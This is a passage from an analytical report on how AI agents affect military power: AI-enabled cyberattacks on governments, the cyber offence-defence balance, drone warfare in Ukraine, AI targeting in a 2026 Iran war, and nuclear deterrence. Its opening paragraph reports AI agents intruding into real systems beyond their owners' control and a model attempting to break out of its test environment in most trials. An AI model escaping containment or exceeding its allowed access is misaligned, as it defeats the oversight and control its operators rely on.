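These intrusions show that agents can reach working systems as well as simulated ones, and that the owners did not fully control their agents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a state that ran a million missions could expect about 21 incidents, and one of them might hit a neutral country or a hospital. OpenAI reports that Astra did not try to break out in a later test modelled on its own incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's later decision to shelve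 GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this improvement may not last.

Attackers used AI against several governments in the autumn. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Britain's welfare and pensions department had to take some services offline, and that the European Commission first detected an attack on 22 October. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reported four weeks later that some EU digital tools were still offline, though most had returned. Canada closed its online system for export permits after finding a breach on 25 November and reopened it three days later.

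Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that the attackers in the EU case reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program that runs attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using it too. If the report is right, a state doesn't need a lead in AI agents to disrupt a government, because anyone can download software that does it. The attacks caused inconvenience and were probably expensive, but there is no sign that any of these governments changed its policy to suit the attackers.

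### Whether defenders gain as much

An agent that can find a software flaw can also help to fix it. Withers writes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it lets defenders monitor far more activity than people could and respond at once. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI. If the leading companies give defenders a few months' head start with each new model, defenders could fix many flaws before a rival's agents are good enough to find them.

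Whether AI agents help attackers or defenders more may depend on money. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the programmer Drew Breunig, who reasons that if agents keep finding flaws as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. Suppose a thorough search costs $20,000. An attacker can pick one target and pay that once, while a government with 1,000 different systems has to pay $20 million to search them all. But if all 1,000 run the same software, one search and one repair could protect them all. Agents may therefore make common software safer while unusual systems, such as an old program that controls a single waterworks, stay exposed.

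Partly for this reason, Withers expects the advantage to move towards attackers if the best agents stay expensive to run. He adds that attackers can tolerate mistakes more easily. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker's agent that fails can often try elsewhere. Repairs also take time. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. In a week, GPT-6.2 Astra could make about ten attempts, each as long as its typical run on Zero Energy.

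Attackers can also lose a route into a system by using it, because once defenders discover the route, they and other organisations can close it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore lists fleeting superiority as a feature of cyber conflict, but it also lists the ability to regenerate lost capabilities quickly. Agents might make this regeneration considerably faster, and closing a route would then gain defenders less time.

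*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, which seems right. Sceptics of the more alarming forecasts note that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. The attacks on governments that autumn make this less reassuring, although they were not catastrophes either. A state with more agents than its rival should be able to attack and defend more systems at once, but the United States, which probably has the most agents, also has an enormous number of privately owned networks to protect.

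### What would replace a blockade, a bombing campaign or an invasion

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber operations with AI now rival physical weapons. To substitute for those weapons, the operations would need effects that last as long as the war aim requires.

A blockade has to keep trade low for months. NotPetya showed how hard that is when it shut down the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, in 2017. Maersk's staff worked by hand, kept most of the cargo moving and rebuilt the network in about ten days. An attacker would have to break in again and again. If each repair takes r days, and the attacker then needs a days to get back in, the system is offline for a share of the time equal to

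r / (r + a)

The table compares a human team that needs 90 days to prepare each attack with agents that work as fast as they did on Zero Energy.

| Time to break in again | Offline, if repairs take 3 days | Offline, if repairs take 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (one human team) | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 63 percent | 36 percent |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 82 percent | 61 percent |

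Three days is about how long Canada's export permit system was closed. The figures for agents are probably far too high, because they assume that agents always get in and that defenders learn nothing from one attack to the next. Still, the table shows why agents could make cyberattack more valuable. A state that can break in again within a day can keep a service down for most of a month, which one human team could not do.

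Bombing campaigns destroy things that take a long time to replace. Wiping a computer does not achieve this if its owner has a backup. A cyberattack would have to damage machinery, as Stuxnet did, preferably large electrical transformers or other equipment that can take more than a year to replace. The closest of AISI's tests to this kind of attack is its Cooling Tower range, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. By May, the best model had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. However, one such attack would do far less damage than a bombing campaign.

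Scale also makes reliability more important. Suppose an attacker wants to black out a country by disabling at least 80 of 100 control centres on the same morning, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. With a 90 percent success rate, the plan works more than 99 percent of the time. With a 70 percent rate, it works only about 2 percent of the time. If the attacker must disable all 100, as it might in a strike meant to leave a rival unable to respond, such as one on its nuclear command, even a 90 percent rate gives a chance of about 1 in 38,000. In practice the attempts would not be independent. If all the centres share a flaw, an attacker could use it to disable every one of them, unless a single repair fixes it first.

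AISI has too few results to tell these success rates apart. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would solve 12 runs out of 12 about 7 percent of the time. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would need both a higher success rate than anyone has yet demonstrated and targets that resemble the test.

An invasion puts soldiers in control of territory, which no cyberattack can do. An attacker without soldiers would have to make a government give up territory out of fear of further disruption, and governments can tolerate a lot. War on the Rocks notes that cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, which makes them seem easier to endure. Threats of cyberattack are also hard to make convincing, because a state that proves it can get into a rival's power grid helps the rival lock it out, whereas a fleet is still dangerous after the rival has seen it.

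Cyberattack is more likely to help an invasion than to replace one. According to Withers, US intelligence believes Chinese hackers have already gained access to American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise set in 2027, in which members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. The scenario began with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan while preparing cyberattacks. If such attacks delayed American reinforcements by even a week, they could affect the outcome of the war, but only because Chinese ships were already there to take advantage of the delay.

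## What drones and AI have changed in recent wars

Russia and Ukraine have fought with millions of cheap drones, and the United States used AI software to help choose targets in Iran. These wars are the best evidence so far on whether AI makes factories more or less important in war. The answer depends partly on how much an army gains from more weapons compared with better ones.

### Lanchester's square law

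The British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied this trade-off during the First World War. Suppose one side has A aircraft, each of which destroys α enemy aircraft an hour, and the other has B aircraft, each of which destroys β. The two sides then lose aircraft at these rates:

rate of change of A = −βB

rate of change of B = −αA

It follows that αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive, the first side still has aircraft when the second has none left. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. A force outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective as its opponent's to be an even match.

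A larger force has an advantage both because it fires more shots and because it gives the enemy more targets. When three drones meet one fighter, all three can shoot at it, but it can shoot at only one of them at a time.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can reach the enemy and finds a new target as soon as it destroys one. It fails when a force can't concentrate its fire. For example, a column of tanks on a narrow road can use only the guns at the front. It also fails when gunners fire into an area without seeing what is there, because a larger force then gives them more to hit. In both cases strength depends on numbers rather than their square, so a force outnumbered three to one needs three times the effectiveness per unit instead of nine. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 for modern battles, as a compromise.

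Missile attacks need a different model, because the defender can shoot missiles down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published one in 1995:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship

Numbers matter a great deal once an attacker has enough missiles to overwhelm the defence. If a fleet can intercept 40 missiles at once, an attack with 40 achieves nothing, but an attack with 60 gets 20 through. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, uses both Lanchester's laws and Hughes's equations to explain the effects of cheap drones.

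### RAND's case for large numbers of cheap drones

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, examines how AI would affect four contests that recur in most wars: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette et al. call their assessment preliminary, and their calculations illustrate an argument about forces that nobody has built yet.

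ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a battle between 300 excellent autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones, in which each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. Under Lanchester's equations, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The fighters' strength is therefore 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones would win with about 304 left. The fighters would destroy only about two drones for each fighter lost, because each would face about three opponents.

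The ninefold edge is based on Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which Burdette and his co-authors estimate had roughly this advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They suggest that this is about the largest advantage any state could expect over a sophisticated rival. This is a weak basis for a limit, since people who expect AI agents to decide wars think the agents will bring much larger leads. If each fighter were 25 times as effective as a drone, the drone side would need five times as many aircraft.

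AI changes the calculation by lowering the cost of aircraft, because a drone doesn't need a cockpit, an ejection seat or years of pilot training. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The next table applies this ratio to the 300 fighters and shows the results if the square law holds fully, partly or not at all.

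| Exponent on numbers | Drones needed to match 300 fighters | Cost, in fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 191 |
| 1.5 (compromise) | about 1,300 | 276 |
| 1 (no concentration of fire) | 2,700 | 574 |

The 950 drones in RAND's example lose if the exponent is below about 1.9, so the result depends heavily on the square law being almost exactly right. The broader claim, that cheap drones give more strength for the same money, barely holds at an exponent of 1.5. It would also be weaker if the better aircraft were also uncrewed, because they would then cost less than a J-20.

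Drones with short range and small payloads will not replace every expensive weapon. Costly aircraft and missiles will keep important roles, according to a study summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The study recommends experiments with attritable aircraft (ones cheap enough to lose in large numbers) that don't need runways. Such aircraft would help in a war with China, whose missiles could damage American airbases in the western Pacific.

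### Hiding, command and cyber defence

AI makes it easier to find enemy forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. According to RAND's study, AI is also likely to help forces hide. The study describes "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Suppose a sensor flags 90 percent of real missile launchers and 10 percent of decoys. If 20 launchers hide among 1,000 decoys, it flags 18 launchers and 100 decoys, so about five in six missiles fired at flagged targets would be wasted.

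The study also gives a mathematical reason why better computers won't remove this problem. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast. This reason seems weaker than the one about decoys, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and computers often find good approximate answers to such problems. A commander needs a picture good enough to act on, which may be much easier to produce than a perfect one.

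The study favours mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, over having a single AI system at headquarters direct everything. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. More capable AI at either end doesn't remove this difference, particularly when the enemy is jamming the radio links between them.

Burdette and his co-authors expect AI to help cyber defence most by writing software with fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. This is a long-term hope, because armed forces will be running old software for many years. There is also a risk that an attacker who takes over the AI system guarding a network may gain access to the whole network.

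The study warns the United States against assuming it will have an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and advises it to plan for rivals that adapt. It therefore gives little support to the view that the leader in agents will win. It also says that using AI well will be as much a problem of organisation as of technology, which supports the view that skill decides the outcome.

### Why cheap drones could make factories more valuable

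Under the square law, doubling the number of drones quadruples a force's strength, while doubling each drone's effectiveness only doubles the force's strength. If China made 1.6 times as many drones as the United States, in line with its lead in manufacturing, each American drone would need to be about 2.6 times as effective as a Chinese one to compensate. If China made ten times as many, each American drone would need to be 100 times as effective.

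Better software could plausibly overcome the smaller of these gaps. If 30 percent of a state's drones hit their targets and better guidance raised that to 80 percent, each drone would be about 2.7 times as effective, and a single update could improve the whole stock. Accuracy alone could not make up for a tenfold gap in numbers, though, because even drones that never missed would be only just over three times as effective as those that hit 30 percent of the time. AI agents would have to help close that gap in another way, such as by designing drones that are far harder to shoot down.

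A lead in quality can also shrink during a war. Peter Layton of the Griffith Asia Institute, drawing on a RAND study of the lessons China has taken from Ukraine, describes a long war that would favour China. American industry could not replace combat losses quickly, so the United States would gradually lose its technological advantage. The best weapons would run out first, since a state usually has few of them and they take the longest to replace.

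### How many drones Ukraine and Russia have used

The war in Ukraine is the best test of cheap drones used in large numbers. Ukraine's government reported making about 2.2 million drones in 2024, or roughly 6,000 a day, and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. These figures are claims by governments at war, and they cover drones of very different sizes.

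Most of the small drones used in the Russo-Ukrainian War are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching through a camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

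Both estimates can be right because the drones are so cheap. Each drone costs about $500 and 30 percent get through, so a hit costs about $1,700, although one hit often fails to destroy an armoured vehicle. An army can accept a high failure rate when each failure costs a few hundred dollars, whereas a failed missile may cost millions. AI may therefore be reliable enough to guide a drone even if it is too unreliable to plan an operation.

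Cheap drones seem to have made it harder for either side to advance on land in Ukraine, since a column of vehicles in the open attracts attacks within minutes. Russia gained about 4,000 square kilometres in 2024 and somewhat more in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory each year. In a few weeks of September 2022, when both armies had far fewer drones, Ukraine retook more land around Kharkiv than Russia captured in all of 2024. This fits Fearon's guess that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers.

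The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also attributed the lack of a decisive edge to each side quickly copying the other. Russian forces soon adopted the commercial and home-made attack drones that Ukraine had used. Ukraine couldn't fully match Russia's larger military drones because they contain technology that isn't sold to the public, so Russia's lead in these lasted longer.

Drones changed more at sea than on land. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used explosive uncrewed boats and missiles to drive Russian warships out of the western Black Sea and reopen a route for its grain exports. This may be because Russia had a few dozen large ships that it could not quickly replace or hide on open water. Ukraine also needed only to stop Russia from using the sea, not to occupy it.

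### What drones replaced

Drones took over much of the work of artillery and anti-tank missiles within about 15 kilometres of the front, partly because shells were scarce. Ukraine ran very low on shells in early 2024, when American aid was delayed, and its drone makers could increase production faster than shell factories could. Drones also replaced many human scouts.

Drones can't do everything that artillery does. A small drone carries a kilogram or two of explosive, whereas a standard Russian heavy shell weighs more than 40 kilograms. Fog, strong wind and jamming can keep drones from flying. Guns can fire all night in bad weather and can force soldiers to stay under cover without hitting any of them. Russia also relied on glide bombs, many of 500 kilograms or more, to destroy fortified positions that small drones could barely damage.

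Both armies still needed infantry to hold trenches and towns. Soldiers spread out and hid, as one would expect from Biddle's theory, and Russian attacks increasingly began with a few soldiers trying to slip between Ukrainian positions. Even an army that could kill everyone it saw had to send soldiers forward to search cellars and other hiding places.

### How much the drones did by themselves

In 2024 CNAS found that people still piloted most drones and that few drones were networked together. Drone makers have since added guidance software that keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link. The pilot usually picks the target, and the software steers the last few hundred metres. A drone used this way is not a fully autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

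Another response to jamming needed no AI. From 2024, Russia widely used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The cable limits how the drone can manoeuvre and sometimes breaks. Still, these drones gave soldiers much of what they wanted from autonomy years before AI could have provided it as reliably.

Full autonomy could make the number of drones a brigade owns matter more. If a brigade has 3,000 drones but only 30 crews, and each crew flies one drone at a time, it can never have more than 30 in the air. The other 2,970 are spares, and the square law applies only to the 30. If software let each crew direct ten at once, the brigade could attack with 300, and its strength in that attack might rise a hundredfold. But if each crew had been launching one drone ten times a day and now launched ten each time, the brigade's stock would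 last one day instead of ten, which would make it far more dependent on its suppliers.

AI already helps armies decide where to send drones and shells. Rondeaux's *The Algorithmic Fog of War* describes an imagined artillery commander in eastern Ukraine who uses real software to choose between two targets. One system, Delta, ranks one target first, while another, Kropyva, suggests the other, although both draw on the same reports of enemy positions. More than 600,000 of these reports arrive each month, or about 14 a minute. No staff could read them all, so the software is clearly useful. But neither system explains its choice, and the commander has only minutes to decide between them.

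### Who makes the parts

Russia and Ukraine have both built their small drones largely from Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and electronics. In May 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them. China denied favouring either side. Ukraine has tried to become less dependent on Chinese parts, and in March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. That was a tiny share of the 4.5 million drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, and even a motor wound in Ukraine usually needs Chinese magnets.

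This dependence on foreign parts limits how much drones can help weak states. A country can start a drone industry with small workshops and a few engineers, as Ukraine did, but it can't count on making millions of drones a year if a foreign government controls the supply of parts. In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the main supplier of the components both countries need.

### What AI did in the Iran campaign

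The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. An early American count put the number of targets attacked at more than 1,000.

AI software helped American forces choose targets, and Vision of Humanity reported 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. At that pace, 13 officers could still have checked every target if each check took ten minutes, for a total of 150 hours of work. American forces had also spent weeks gathering in the region, long enough to prepare many targets in advance. The speed of the strikes therefore doesn't prove that software chose the targets alone. Measuring what the software added would also require knowing how many strikes there would have been without AI, which can't be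 worked out from their speed.

American forces could find more targets, but this did not let them finish the campaign quickly. They used missiles and interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. HeadTopics' *U.S. and Iran Tensions Surge as Strait of Hormuz Fighting Intensifies* (2026) reports that in early December, nine months after the war began, American forces were still striking Iranian air defences and cruise missile sites along the coast nearly every day. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its details need some caution. If they are right, Iran hid, repaired or replaced many of its launchers, which roughly matches the prediction in RAND's study for a capable hider.

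The same report puts American losses at 69 drones since February, at more than $20 million each. That is at least $1.4 billion, or about 3 percent of the $48.3 billion the Pentagon estimated the war had cost by November. A government can accept losing these drones much more easily than losing crews, but they are far too expensive to lose in the numbers that Ukraine does. For the price of one, Ukraine could buy about 40,000 first-person-view drones, though none could watch a coastline all day from high altitude.

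Iran's command also survived the loss of its leaders. Its armed forces had planned for local units to keep fighting on their own, and they continued to launch missiles and drones at Israel and American bases. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him as supreme leader. Even very good targeting therefore did not cause the collapse that some supporters of the war had hoped for, though a more centralised state might have coped worse.

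### The political result

Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. AP's *US, Israel and Iran agree to a 2-week ceasefire*, from April, judged that Iran could not match its enemies' weapons or control of the air, but that its hold on the strait was a "tremendous strategic advantage". Higher oil prices put pressure on Donald Trump at home and abroad.

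In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. WXXI News' *U.S. and Iran announce a deal to end the war* (2026) reports that Trump had often called for Iran to dismantle its whole nuclear programme but now said it could keep low-level enrichment. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so Iran could sell its oil freely. Geo News' *US and Iran 'electronically' sign ceasefire agreement, details remain unclear* (2026) compared the result with Trump's stated aims, noting that Iran's government was still in power and had not given up its ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

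The deal collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States restored its naval blockade of Iranian ports. By December neither side had got what it wanted. Iran's consumer prices were 85.8 percent higher in November than a year earlier, according to AFP's *‘Break the blockade’*, but Iran still refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the war ended. The Republican Party lost control of the US Congress in November, and many observers partly blamed the war.

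Much of the pressure in the autumn came from ships, mines and missiles. A report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *130 يوماً من الحصار الأمريكي.. هرمز يختنق وإيران تبحث عن مخرج*, cites British figures showing that 263 ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz in the week to 18 November. Before the war about 135 passed each day, so traffic was at 28 percent of its normal level. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP* counts 17 attacks on ships from 1 to 25 November. If roughly 300 ships passed each week, Iran attacked about one in 60, which was enough to keep most of the others away.

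The US Navy had some success in protecting shipping. AVDD cites a military statement that more than 4,000 merchant ships had crossed the strait under American protection in recent months. It also cites an estimate that the region's oil exports had nearly recovered by October, reaching 15 to 16 million barrels a day, but fell to about 13 million in early November. Some of this oil bypassed the strait through a Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea. American software could not find every launcher or remove the mines, though escorts and pipelines could reduce the damage from Iran's attacks.

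The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran might attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States struck again. Governments that want to run many AI agents in a war may therefore have to use scarce interceptors to defend the data centres that the agents run on, as well as cities and airbases.

The Iran campaign is disappointing for people who think AI agents will decide wars, but it does not refute them. The United States was ahead in almost everything, as it was in Afghanistan, so its failure to impose its terms is no more evidence against AI than against aircraft or ships. It lacked a cheap way to reopen a narrow sea route and a political aim that Iran's leaders could accept. Better mine-hunting drones might provide the first, and agents could help design them, though factories would have to build them.

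### Why neither war was a test of agents in command

People planned and directed the campaigns in both wars. No government in either is known to have let AI agents run a whole campaign, deciding where to attack, when to use reserves and what to give up in negotiations. Claude and the targeting software helped American officers with parts of the work, and people piloted most of Ukraine's drones. These wars are therefore good evidence about cheap drones and faster targeting, but not about what a million capable agents could do.

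Better planning might not have saved the United States from its main difficulty in Iran, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. American officers had discussed that possibility for decades, so foreseeing it did not require an agent with a long planning horizon. An agent might have prepared a better response, for example by moving escorts and minesweepers into place first. It might also have advised against the war, but the president could have ignored that advice.

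Iran also had nothing like America's AI, so the war couldn't show what happens when both sides use it. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) discusses how people will keep control of fighting at machine speed. In Iran, an American commander could usually take ten minutes to check a target without losing much. Against an enemy whose agents reacted within seconds, that delay might mean losing a ship, and both sides would be tempted to remove the check.

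A war between the United States and China would begin very differently from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. AEI's *The Future of War* expects stealth aircraft to get through both sides' air defences, and modern ships and submarines to fight on a scale not seen in either war. It also considers how long both countries could fight this way before using up their best weapons, which they can't mass-produce with present technology. American stocks of some missiles fell by half in seven weeks against a much weaker enemy. If the two countries ran out of their best weapons in the first months, they would have to fight with what their factories could still make, and the war might come to look more like the one in Ukraine.

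## Whether nuclear weapons limit any advantage

A state that has lost its fleet and used up its interceptors can still destroy its enemy's cities if some of its nuclear weapons have survived. A secure second-strike capability therefore limits what a rival can gain from a lead in AI agents or ships. The rival may win every battle and still not dare to demand anything the loser would risk nuclear war to keep.

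James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and 2 percent of China's, but that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. On a podcast from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but have little ability to coerce it. The example is imperfect, because North Korea's conventional missiles also threaten Seoul, and nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test.

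Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war. A simple formula gives the highest bid:

highest acceptable risk = value of what is at stake / loss from a nuclear war

Suppose the leader in AI values an island at 10, its rival values it at 50, and either would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The leader will accept up to a 1 percent risk of nuclear war and the rival up to 5 percent, so the rival can take risks that the leader won't. Doubling the strength of the leader's army would not change how much risk either side will accept.

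### What a decisive advantage would require

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because it would bring a "decisive military advantage" over states without it. They argue that such an advantage requires military power to improve very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise build their own systems and keep rough parity. The leader must also undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. They reason that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so, so its lead would not be decisive if China kept its second-strike capability.

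A state could defeat a rival's second strike by destroying the rival's weapons before launch, intercepting them afterwards or blocking the launch order. Missiles in silos are the easiest to find because their positions are known, but AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that destroying a silo takes a nearly direct hit and that silo missiles can launch faster than any other nuclear weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers are much harder to find.

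### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. The ocean distorts sound, merchant ships add noise, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. The search also covers tens of millions of square miles.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellites that can pick up surface wakes. In response, a navy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and guard them with their own sensors.

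Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offers a real but gradual improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive an attack today. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the technologies that threaten these submarines can also protect them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

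The Cold War gives some reason for caution. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking them, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

These assessments mostly concern foreseeable technologies, but AI might speed up the science itself. OpenAI gives the example of undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030, while the US Navy is still building its Columbia-class submarines. Even a fivefold speedup would bring sensing by 2040 to the level otherwise expected in 2080, roughly when the last of those submarines is due to retire. Britain would be more exposed than the United States because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

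Pruet and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Magnetic sensors made with superconductors are extremely sensitive, and they would be easier to use at sea if the superconductors worked at higher temperatures. AI has shown promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

The example includes only the searching side's progress. AI might also speed up work on quieter submarines and better decoys. A navy can't easily rebuild a submarine's hull, but it can change its decoys and patrol routes. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that states worried that submarines will become easy to find at sea could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

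### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews can hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China displays its launchers in parades, which gives a rival pictures for training its software.

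However, a truck can keep moving after the attacker fires, and better software can shorten the time before firing but not the missile's flight. If the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour for the half hour that a missile takes to arrive, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover that circle, or at least 178 if the truck drives twice as fast. These illustrative figures show why a faster truck is a useful countermeasure, although trucks that have to stay on roads would be easier to hit.

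Defenders can also build decoy trucks, put netting over roads or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, concludes that space-based radar is unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile missiles, because it is vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available. A defender therefore doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to protect its mobile missiles.

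### Intercepting missiles

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

AI could help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys, but the software would have to learn from data on a rival's decoys. The rival can hide that data or run misleading missile tests. It can also use hypersonic missiles, whose paths are harder to predict. Winter-Levy says most experts think the attacker will keep its advantage.

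Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Still, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a defence only needs to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, which could be far fewer than a full arsenal.

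### Disrupting command

The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack could disrupt command without destroying these bunkers. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command, but also the most uncertain.

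An attacker's agents would have to stay hidden inside some of the world's best-protected networks. The attacker also could not test its software on the real target, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear war. Defenders can disconnect their systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed codes.

Cutting leaders off from their forces may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon expects any disruption of command to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

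### How reliable a first strike would have to be

One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an attacker has to stop 200 warheads, and stops each one independently with probability q. The chance that none arrives is

q^200

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none arrives | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | about 1 in 28,500 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 13 percent | 2 |
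| 99.9 percent | 82 percent | 0.2 |
| 99.95 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 |

An attacker that wants 90 percent confidence therefore needs to stop each warhead with a probability of about 99.95 percent. It could reach that rate by combining two weaker methods, such as a first strike that destroyed 98 percent of the warheads and defences that stopped 97.5 percent of the rest. But it would need about 6,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that rate. No state can test its methods even once against a rival's whole arsenal.

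In practice, failures would not be independent. Sinking a submarine stops all 200 of its warheads, while missing it may let them all through. The calculation therefore fits missile defence better than submarine hunting, although a single software error could affect every interceptor.

Experts also disagree about whether an attacker needs to stop every weapon the other side could fire back. Most academic theorists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage. US policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the auction example, if AI reduced the leader's loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200, the leader would accept a 5 percent risk and could match its rival's bid for the island. The ability to launch a partly effective first strike could therefore help the leader in a crisis even if it never launched one, provided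 both sides believed the strike would work.

Some writers expect AI to make a first strike possible. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could make tracking satellites, space-based interceptors and precise missiles cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. The argument relies only on known technologies. But a rival would see thousands of new satellites going into orbit and would probably have years to respond.

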